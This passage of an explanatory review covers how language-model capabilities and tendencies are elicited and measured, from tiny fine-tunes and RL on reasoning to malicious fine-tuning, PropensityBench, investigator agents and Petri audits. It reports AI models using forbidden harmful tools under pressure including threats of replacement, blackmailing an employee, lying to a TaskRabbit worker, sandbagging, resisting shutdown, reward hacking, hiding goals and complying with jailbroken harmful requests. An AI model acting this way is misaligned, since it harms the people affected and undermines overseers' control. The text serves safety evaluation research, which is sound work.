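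The gap is the difference between a model's score after pre-training alone and its score after full fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight. If those scores are 30% and 80%, recovering half the gap means scoring 55%. With a password-locked model, the upper score measures what the model could do before any elicitation, but here it may partly reflect what the model learned during full fine-tuning. The lower score may also be low simply because a pre-trained model often fails to answer in the form the test requires.

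Recovery grew with the number of trained parameters along an S-shaped logistic curve. For example, if such a curve on a logarithmic scale passed through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, it would give about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task, including for reasoning models, and when models used more compute to answer. The researchers offer it only as a potential way to distinguish revealing an ability from teaching one.

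Choosing the parameters at random makes the result more convincing than a careful choice would. Specifying which 100 of 7 billion parameters to train takes about 2,700 bits, while their values at 16 bits each take only 1,600, so a careful selection could supply more information than the training itself. Random selection is also a reasonable training method. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* found it competitive with LoRA, the usual method of training a small add-on to the model, when both trained a similar number of parameters.

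### Thirteen parameters and two training methods

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used fewer trained numbers but let each of them affect the whole model. For each weight matrix W in the network, their method, TinyLoRA, computes

W′ = W + v₁D₁ + v₂D₂ + … + vₙDₙ.

Each D is a fixed pattern of changes, built from W and some random numbers. Training adjusts only the values v, and many matrices can share the same values. "Thirteen parameters" therefore means thirteen trained values, each of which can change millions of weights. Together they take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

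Morris's team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K in two ways. The figures are percentages of correct answers, from an untrained score of 76%.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

An evaluator would conclude that the ability takes far more than 120 parameters to bring out if they used supervised fine-tuning, but that 13 are nearly enough if they used reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning has to store every detail of the example solutions, including wording that has nothing to do with being right. Reinforcement learning provides at most one bit per answer, but that bit indicates whether the answer is right, which is what the evaluator cares about.

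Much of the rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K could come from format. The same paper also reports a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from another team's evaluation. If both figures are right, the test setup alone can change the score by 12 points. The gains on harder benchmarks are better evidence. After reinforcement learning on MATH problems that changed 196 parameters, the model's score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, rose from 30.0% to 57.5%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, it rose from 3.3% to 16.7%, or from about one problem to five. A change of 196 numbers can't contain solutions to problems the model never trained on, so these gains are also evidence from transfer, though only between kinds of mathematics.

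Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score. Morris's team mentions that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. If so, the small number of parameters Qwen needed would partly reflect how easily training brings back remembered material. The result would still be informative, but it would be weaker evidence about reasoning.

### Counting bits

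The number of examples and the number of parameters can't be compared directly, but both can be converted into bits. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score, given access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or the parameter values of an add-on.

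On GSM8K, the three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Raising it another 6 points required a program of about 151 kilobytes. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and add-ons among the longest. Parameter counts can therefore overstate how much information an ability needs, because a prompt or a few examples might reach the same score with fewer bits.

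The lengths are only upper bounds, because no method is guaranteed to find the shortest program, and they don't include the work of searching for it.

The target score matters as well. Critics of the idea that fine-tuning merely reveals abilities had shown that a few examples often don't bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model can need little information to reach most of that performance but far more to gain the last few points. This seems right, so a claim that an ability was latent is incomplete without a target score.

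A claim that an ability is taught or latent is also incomplete without the version of the model tested. After pre-training, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed programs of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After the developer's post-training, lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score. The same ability would look taught in the pre-trained version and latent in the post-trained one. Part of the change occurred because the developer had included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training.

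Donoway's team measures information during training. The model sees the training examples in order, and before it trains on each one, the evaluator records its surprise at the correct answer, −log₂ of the probability it gave that answer. The excess description length is then

EDL = Σ (surprise at each example − L),

where L is the finished model's average surprise at new examples. Suppose two models start by guessing on a four-option test, at 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits. One of them stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops to 0.2 at once, which gives an EDL of 18 bits. The other improves in a straight line over 2,000 examples, which gives 1,800 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second model absorbed a hundred times as much information.

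*Bits That Count* applied this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction-following and multi-step reasoning. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to achieve a large part of the model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the pattern to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

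Changes in the information gained per example also help to distinguish teaching a new ability from revealing an existing one. With a new ability, the gain per example can rise for a while, because the model can't generalise until it has seen enough of the parts. A model that learns to write "The answer is" before its answer also shows a quick early gain, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They also show that the result depends on the training procedure, so EDL values are comparable only when that procedure is the same. Neither study establishes a fixed number of bits that separates revealing an ability from teaching one.

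### Does reinforcement learning add anything to reasoning?

The best-known dispute over whether training reveals abilities or teaches them concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use to train reasoning models. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs software tests, and rewards the model if the answer passes. The method raises scores a great deal, and many researchers took this to mean that models were discovering new ways to reason.

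Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with repeated sampling in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images, and measured pass@k for k up to 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the share solved at k = 128 was about 9 percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version.

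An invented example shows how training can have both effects. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. Pass@1 is now 45%, but pass@256 has fallen to 50%. In a real training run, Yue's team saw pass@1 on the training problems rise from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

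Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. In GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one solution with correct reasoning. In AIME 2024, 5 of 6 did, leaving aside one unclear case. The results were the same in programming, where guessing rarely works. Guessing therefore explains little of the base models' advantage.

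Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two AIME problems. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, raised the curve at every k. This suggests that the distilled model learned something from those solutions that the base model didn't have.

In practice, users don't get pass@256 performance when they can't tell which attempt is right. Training that makes a model succeed most of the time gives them a useful ability, however much of it came from the base model. For a risk assessment, that change can matter as much as a new skill. Repeated sampling also stops being a meaningful test at extreme values of k, since random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Yue's team acknowledges this but argues that k = 128 or 1,024 is still realistic.

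### Sampling without any training

If reinforcement learning only makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by drawing whole answers with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the complete answer and α > 1.

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. Suppose a model starts with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. A has ten equally likely continuations and B has only one, so each full answer starting with A has a probability of 6%, and the one starting with B has 40%. With α = 4, power sampling chooses B 99.5% of the time. A temperature of 0.25 applies the same exponent to the first word alone and chooses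 A 84% of the time. Power sampling thus favours openings that lead to a high-probability answer.

The program repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and keeps or rejects each rewrite by a rule that favours likely answers, because computing these probabilities exactly would require listing every possible answer. Karan and Du report single-attempt performance about equal to, and sometimes better than, that of a leading reinforcement learning method. Their procedure is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

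Zhang, Lu and colleagues present the strongest challenge so far in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and compared the trained model with the base model run in several ways. The figures are the percentages of questions answered correctly in one attempt.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 71.1 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
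| Base model, greedy decoding | 71.8 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 73.5 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| Base model with some tokens from the trained model | 85.3 | 23.1 | 21.0 |
| Trained model | 84.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

Power sampling recovered less than a fifth of the gain on MATH-500 and did no better than greedy decoding on AIME. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may have hurt its results, since the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Such comparisons also depend on the quality of the reinforcement learning, because a weak training run is easy to match. Still, the result rules out a general claim that sampling can replace training.

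In the experiment in the fourth row of the table, the base model wrote most of each answer, but the program inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain across 120 AIME problems (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

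The experiment shows where in an answer the gain arises, but it doesn't show that the base model already knew how to solve the problems. The trained model supplied only 4% of the tokens, but the combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so this came to about 250 tokens per answer. Each was chosen in light of everything before it, and together they could provide a lot of guidance. When the program instead inserted the base model's own top-ranked token at such positions, after the same opening, accuracy reached only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% using the trained model's choices.

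The mixture of tokens also kept more variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. Zhang and colleagues note that the mixture has to run both models at every step, so an equal number of attempts doesn't mean equal compute.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a training method that uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, which shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves beyond the base model. This hardly contradicts Yue's team, however, because the guidance brings in new reasoning from outside, as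 distillation does.

Current evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on its own mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions the base model could already reach. This evidence comes largely from small open models and fairly short training runs, and Yue's team leaves open whether much longer runs would change the result. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do shouldn't rely on the trained version alone, because the base model may solve problems that the trained version no longer can.

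### Fine-tuning as an attacker would

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, so a test of the published version alone underestimates the risk. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them as a malicious user might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. The test is in best-case mode because OpenAI was trying to find the highest skill the models could reach, while "worst case" in the title describes the user.

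For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning with web browsing. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a system to find hidden text. The fine-tuned models did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the High level of its risk framework in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly extend what was possible in biology, but not substantially. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

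OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the larger model failed to reach High even with the company's "field-leading training stack". This result is worth taking seriously because few attackers could train a model better than OpenAI could in 2025. But it becomes weaker evidence of how far attackers could raise the model's capabilities as training methods improve. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a result that allowed the release.

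While the gpt-oss study measured how far an attacker could raise a model's ability, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested how much fine-tuning a defence can withstand. The researchers filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pre-training data, so that the model would have little such knowledge for an attacker to draw out and the attacker would have to teach it instead. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

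These two figures make the claim much more useful than a statement that the models "resist fine-tuning". If one developer's model reaches a dangerous score after 500 steps and another's after 50,000, both developers could truthfully report that their model resisted a 100-step attack. When a report states the amount of fine-tuning, a second team can repeat the attack, double it, and find out where the defence fails.

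The number of steps means little without the number of tokens, because the trainer decides how much text to use in each step. Even the number of tokens can give the wrong impression of difficulty. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter and token. A single data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in about nine hours, so overcoming the defence takes an attacker little computing time. Collecting the text is harder, because at 10,000 tokens per scientific article the attacker would need 30,000 articles, unless they repeat the same text or have another model write more.

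A stated amount of pressure also covers only the kind of attack the evaluator tried. Resistance to training on text doesn't imply resistance to reinforcement learning with a web browser, which OpenAI used. A model that never learned certain facts may still be able to use them when a search engine supplies them.

### What fine-tuning costs as a measurement

Fine-tuning changes what the evaluator wants to measure, and it can lower a score as well as raise it. A model can memorise its training examples without getting any better at new ones. If the labels are random, for example, it can learn every label in the training set and still do no better than chance on the test. Training for too long, or with too large a step size, can make the model worse at new questions than it was before. Evaluators can guard against this by using a separate development set to decide when to stop. Zhang's team did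 this, and also removed AIME problems from the training data before using them as a test.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the test doesn't cover. In experiments by Yue's team, reinforcement learning increased the number of problems that the model never solved. A common safeguard, penalizing KL divergence from the original model, left pass@1 about the same but gave a much lower pass@128 than training without the penalty. An evaluator who reports only single attempts would miss such a loss. Lost abilities also don't protect against an attacker, who can keep the original weights and use each version for what it does best.

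The result also depends on the trainer's skill. Morris's team tried seven learning rates, which control the size of each training step, with three random seeds each, and kept the best rate for each number of parameters. Someone who tried a single rate could have found a much smaller gain and attributed this to the model. The choice of method can also mislead. Chen and colleagues trained only the output layer of a model, found that this wasn't enough for GSM8K, and concluded that reasoning required more than superficial changes. Vergara-Browne's team tested the same method on Olmo3 7B and found that other kinds of fine-tuning reached higher scores while adding less information.

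## Experiments on model tendencies under increasing pressure

More elicitation can improve an estimate of a model's capability and distort an estimate of its propensity. Capability is a maximum over suitable test setups, while propensity is an average over the situations in which people use the model:

rate of the behaviour = Σ w(x)·p(x)

Here w(x) is the share of all use that situation x accounts for, and p(x) is the probability that the model shows the behaviour in that situation. A search for prompts finds an x with a high p(x), but it doesn't measure w(x). Suppose a search finds a prompt that makes a model lie 90% of the time, and only one conversation in ten million resembles it. That prompt adds 9 lies per 100 million conversations to the overall rate. The search shows that the model can be made to lie, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the model lies in ordinary use.

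Selection bias can also inflate the result, as it can in a search for the best prompt. Suppose a team drafts 500 scenarios and runs each one 20 times, and the model misbehaves in 1% of runs whatever the scenario. About eight of the scenarios will show misbehaviour in at least 10% of their runs by chance. Rerunning those eight would reveal that their high rates were due to chance. But a scenario that hardly any user would ever create could really make the model misbehave half the time, and rerunning it would not show that it is rare.

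Both problems come from elicitation pressure. Situational pressure can also raise p(x), but without any search, and a test can have either kind, both or neither:

| Scenario | Result if the researcher uses the first draft | Result if the researcher keeps the worst of many drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | How the model behaves in one ordinary situation | An innocent-looking prompt can trigger the behaviour |
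| Stressful | How the model behaves under this kind of stress | The behaviour is possible under stress |

### Raising the stress with a fixed script

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) raised situational pressure step by step, without any search. In each of their 979 scenarios, an agent has a job in an invented workplace and two tools that could complete its task. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the software behind the tool, so it can't fix the problem. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an agent copying itself or taking control of other agents. All the tools are simulated.

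Language models wrote the scenarios, and 54 reviewers checked them for realism and coherence. The researchers removed the ones reviewers found incoherent. The basis for removal matters because selecting scenarios for misbehaviour would have added elicitation pressure.

A run starts with the task alone. The agent then receives up to twelve messages, each more stressful than the last, from senders who range from an automated notification system to senior executives. Every run uses one of six types of pressure:

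| Type of pressure | Mildest form | Strongest form |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The deadline is over six months away | Less than an hour remains |
| Money | Revenue falls by 1–5% | The company is close to bankruptcy |
| Self-preservation | Rumours of a replacement for the agent | Replacement is imminent |
| Power | Influence over the agent's own task | Influence over almost the whole organisation |
| Scarce resources | 95–99% of processing power left | Less than 1% left |
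| Weak oversight | People review most of the agent's actions | People review only catastrophes |

The agent has up to 12 turns at each of the 13 levels, including the calm one, and its whole history stays in the prompt. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has received every message. The score is the percentage of runs in which the agent used the forbidden tool. The last column below comes from runs in which the researchers gave that tool a harmless-sounding name.

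| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models correctly answered no in more than 99% of cases. For the three models with the lowest scores under pressure, the tool's name affected the score far more than the pressure did. Twelve messages of pressure added 8 percentage points to o4-mini's score, while renaming the tool added more than 43, although its function and the warning about it stayed the same.

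The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% overstates the effect of stress, because an agent under pressure also gets more chances to misbehave. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of runs at the calm level. If it had the same 4.7% chance at each of 13 independent levels, it would use the tool in about 46.5% of runs, which is very close to its actual rate under pressure. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its actual rate, so something beyond repetition affected that model. It gives 25% for o3, more than twice the actual rate, probably because a model that avoids the tool in one round of a scenario tends to avoid it in the next. The levels clearly aren't independent, so the match for GPT-4o may be a coincidence.

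Over 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. This is some evidence that the messages had an effect, but each one also prompted the model to resume the task. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the levels, but this didn't end the run, and each time it received the next, more stressful message. Runs with twelve neutral reminders in place of the pressure messages would separate the effect of stress from that of repetition, but the main comparison doesn't include any.

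Sehwag and colleagues use fixed messages that don't adapt to the model, which they contrast with jailbreaking, where an attacker adjusts each attempt. They list this as a limitation because adaptive messages might uncover more misbehaviour. Adaptive messages probably would, but they would also add elicitation pressure. Fixed messages are better for comparing models, because with adaptive ones a model's score would partly reflect how well the adapting program handled that model.

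The averages don't estimate how often agents misbehave in actual use, where the permitted tool usually works. The 12 models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Pushing a trait in both directions

A PropensityBench score is always better when it is lower. With a trait such as caution, a model can fail by having too much of it or too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, designed a measure for such traits by extending item response theory, a statistical method for exams. In that theory, a question's difficulty and a test taker's ability lie on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The new version gives each question an "ideal band" instead of a single difficulty. A model is likely to succeed if its level of the trait falls inside the band:

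P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's level of the trait, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band, and a sets how sharply success falls off at the ends. The factor A makes success certain in the middle of the band.

In the researchers' example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the best choice. A reckless model takes the third and an overcautious model takes the first. The band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. With a basic steepness of 1, which the researchers increase for narrower bands, the formula gives a success rate of 100% at −1, about 54% at 1 and about 17% at 2. No honest task needs more of a trait such as a tendency to sabotage, so the band for such a trait has only an upper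 limit.

To measure a model's level, the researchers had GPT-4.1 assign a band to every question using a written scale, then found the value of θ that best fitted the model's right and wrong answers. They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four traits: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge.

The 12 models were GPT-4o, o1 and ten models from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1). Each model answered with no system prompt and with seven graded system prompts, which pushed it from one extreme of the trait (−3) to the other (+3). These prompts are a simple form of elicitation because they request the trait directly, without a search or any stress in the scenario.

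Most models followed the prompts closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between the requested and measured levels for most combinations of model and trait. There were exceptions, such as Nemotron, whose correlation for introversion was only 0.12. Without a system prompt, one Llama model scored −2.79 on the caution scale, close to the reckless extreme. Tests with and without prompts measure different things, since a model that is neutral by default may still become reckless when a user asks it to.

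The researchers also tested whether traits help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained a program to make this prediction from ratings of the abilities each question requires, then added ratings of the traits. They scored the predictions by the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 if the program were guessing.

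Adding the rating for answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average score for models with the neutral prompt from 0.673 to 0.689 on 360 questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer. When the program learned from five of six existing benchmarks and predicted answers on the sixth, trait ratings raised the score by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of 12 models. When it learned from all six, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

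Traits therefore helped slightly with unfamiliar benchmarks. These experiments tested predictions of right and wrong answers, mainly to exam-style questions, so they don't show whether the method could predict deception or sabotage. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect traits to matter more in long agent tasks, which they haven't yet tested.

### Training a model to find the prompt

An investigator agent searches for prompts that make another model, the target, behave in a chosen way. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained one from Llama 3.1 8B and used the same model as the main target:

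1. They recorded the target's responses to a large number of prompts, then fine-tuned the investigator to work backwards and write a prompt that could have led to a given response.
2. The investigator wrote several prompts for each response they wanted. They measured how probable each prompt made that response and trained the investigator to prefer the better prompt in each pair. This method is called direct preference optimisation.
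3. They repeated the second step in several rounds, with a penalty for prompts like those from earlier rounds. Without the penalty, the investigator tended to settle on asking the target to repeat the desired text.
4. In the test, the investigator wrote 25 prompts for each behaviour, and the researchers kept the one with the best score.

Some behaviours have only a description, such as "supports this misconception". For these, the investigator first wrote a response that fitted the description and then looked for a prompt that would produce it. A language model judged the results. The figures show the percentage of chosen behaviours that the investigator elicited.

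| Behaviour | Fine-tuning only | With preference optimisation | With repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with 50 harmful requests | 42 | 98 | 98 |
| Supporting common misconceptions | 81.7 | 83.7 | 85.2 |
| Showing signs of a mental disorder | 75.5 | 80.6 | 80.7 |

Preference optimisation greatly increased the success rate on harmful requests, which the target's developers had trained it to refuse. It made little difference on misconceptions, where fine-tuning and choosing among 25 prompts had already achieved most of the success. The repeated rounds mainly added variety. When the researchers pooled the prompts from three rounds, 75 per misconception, the success rate rose to 93%.

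The 85% is the share of misconceptions for which a trained investigator found a working prompt, not the rate at which Llama makes things up. If each prompt had only a 7% chance of working and the attempts were independent, an investigator that tried 25 prompts per misconception would still find a working one for 84% of them.

The successful prompts also differ greatly in how likely a user is to write them, though each counts as one success. A curious user might well ask which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke bulls, and Llama's answer to that prompt supported the myth that red enrages them. Another prompt was a dramatic first-person account of turning into a vampire, and Llama replied that vampire saliva contains an enzyme that alters DNA. The judge counted this as a false belief about vampires, but Llama could just as well have been playing along with a story.

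Li and colleagues rewarded natural language, so their prompts are closer to what a user would write than the gibberish some other search methods produce. But a fluent prompt can still be extremely rare. Li and colleagues also gave the investigator the desired response and trained it using the target's exact probabilities, which ordinary users never see.

The prompts worked less well on other companies' models. Prompts for harmful requests succeeded 98% of the time on a larger Llama model, but at most 28% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers replaced the real user conversations in the first step with synthetic ones, the success rate fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude. The real conversations may contain human-written jailbreaks, which the investigator could have learned to reuse.

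Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of the researchers work, has since tried to get closer to measuring how often a behaviour occurs. On 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab describes its "propensity bound", a lower bound on how often a model's responses meet a written description. Agents trained with reinforcement learning search for realistic prompts that bring out the behaviour. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce explains that very rare behaviours give such an agent almost no successes to learn from, and that the bound provides a smoother reward. The lab also varies individual features of the input to see how each affects the behaviour. This helps identify dangerous situations, but it does not show how often those situations occur.

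### Automated audits with Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that tests behaviour in long conversations without training an investigator. A researcher describes what to test in a short instruction called a seed. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates the tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. In Petri's first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse.

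Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. The documentation for the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists over 170 built-in seeds. The auditor can roll a conversation back and try a different approach.

Petri can apply both kinds of pressure. A seed may describe a stressful situation, and the auditor searches when it reacts to each answer and retries after a failure. Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, examines particular behaviours in depth. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, the latest version of Petri works with Bloom, so a researcher can survey many behaviours with Petri and study a suspicious one with Bloom.

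Reports of Petri results convey the strength of the elicitation by describing the test setup. *Petri*, a third-party page of notes, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was tested with 362 fixed seeds, two auditor models and three judge models, with scores averaged over all of them. These details help others repeat the test, but they don't measure elicitation pressure, which also depends on the number of turns and the auditor's skill. If a later auditor is better at manipulation, it will apply more pressure with the same seeds, and an unchanged target will look worse. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs the same auditors as well as the same seeds. Running the seeds with increasing numbers of turns or retries would show how quickly misbehaviour grows with pressure.

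A model may also recognise the test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how hard it is to distinguish Petri's transcripts from real use. It studied audits for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%. Indistinguishable transcripts would score about 50%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly.

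Audits can also miss a model's bad tendencies. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes tests of an earlier Anthropic agent on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings increased the elicitation pressure and raised this to 42%. The search still failed more than half the time, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no bad tendencies.

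### The dispute over contrived tests

In the 1970s, several research teams believed they were teaching apes to use language. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who worked with a chimpanzee called Nim, then went through hours of video and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, risks the same mistake. The group works at AISI and doesn't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. Its complaint is that many experiments lead the model towards the alarming result:

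- In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to them about being blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf, and the prompts aren't public.
- In a blackmail experiment, a model playing a company's assistant threatened to reveal an employee's affair. The designers acknowledged that their scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model.
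- In a study of sandbagging, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The models did so, which is also what one would expect from models that simply follow instructions.

In the TaskRabbit story, a person steered the model, while in the blackmail scenario, the pressure was built into the situation. In both cases, readers also need to know how many versions the researchers tried before getting the result.

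Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to compare each alarming scenario with a control. Some studies tell a model to finish its task no matter what and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. They suggest giving the model an equally conflicting pair of instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its responses vary just as much, the experiment shows that models handle contradictory instructions inconsistently, and self-preservation is not needed to explain the result.

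The main reply is that even rare behaviour matters at scale. Suppose one conversation in ten million resembles the blackmail scenario, and the model resorts to blackmail in half of those. With 100 million conversations a day, the model would resort to blackmail five times a day, even though it does so in only one conversation in 20 million. A developer would want to know about this behaviour no matter how artificial the test that revealed it was.

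Summerfield and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply and answer that a single incident may be random. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and we can tell which only by observing the player repeatedly. They also argue that high stakes don't justify accepting weaker evidence, because doing so invites confirmation bias and could discredit the whole field.

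They are right that a rate from a scenario built to produce blackmail can't support a claim about what models usually do, which is what the headline "AI resorts to blackmail" suggests. Their argument is weaker against the claim that the behaviour is possible. If the blackmail recurs when researchers rerun the scenario, the developer has a reproducible fault to fix, and how often users will encounter it affects only how urgent the fix is.

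They also argue that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to is much less worrying, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This is reassuring only if those people mean well.

Newer tests meet some of these objections. PropensityBench uses thousands of runs rather than a single anecdote and includes a condition without pressure, but its permitted tool never works, so the model still can't complete the task by permitted means. Kissane and colleagues found that more realistic audits produced about as much reward hacking, which suggests that artificial settings don't always inflate results. But the finding covers only one behaviour, and most of the improved transcripts were still recognisable as tests.

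Neither side has measured w(x), the share of real use that resembles the contrived scenarios. Developers could estimate it from their usage records by counting how often an agent has a goal, a person in its way, damaging information about that person and no legitimate alternative. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare behaviour start from requests that resemble real ones, so they can be used to estimate risk in deployment, unlike results from a hand-built blackmail scenario.

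## What developers, official evaluators and rules require and report

Researchers who study elicitation can choose their methods and take as long as they need. A developer deciding whether to release a model works to a deadline, and outside testers may have only a few days and no access to the weights. Several organisations have published guidance or rules on how much elicitation a release decision needs, but evaluations often include less.

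### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR designed its 2024 guidelines mainly for testing what an AI agent can do on its own. The aim is a score that reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without the evaluator having to do all that work first. The procedure has five steps:

1. The evaluator does the basic elicitation. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.
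2. The evaluator runs the agent on a development suite, which is a set of practice tasks, and works out why it fails.
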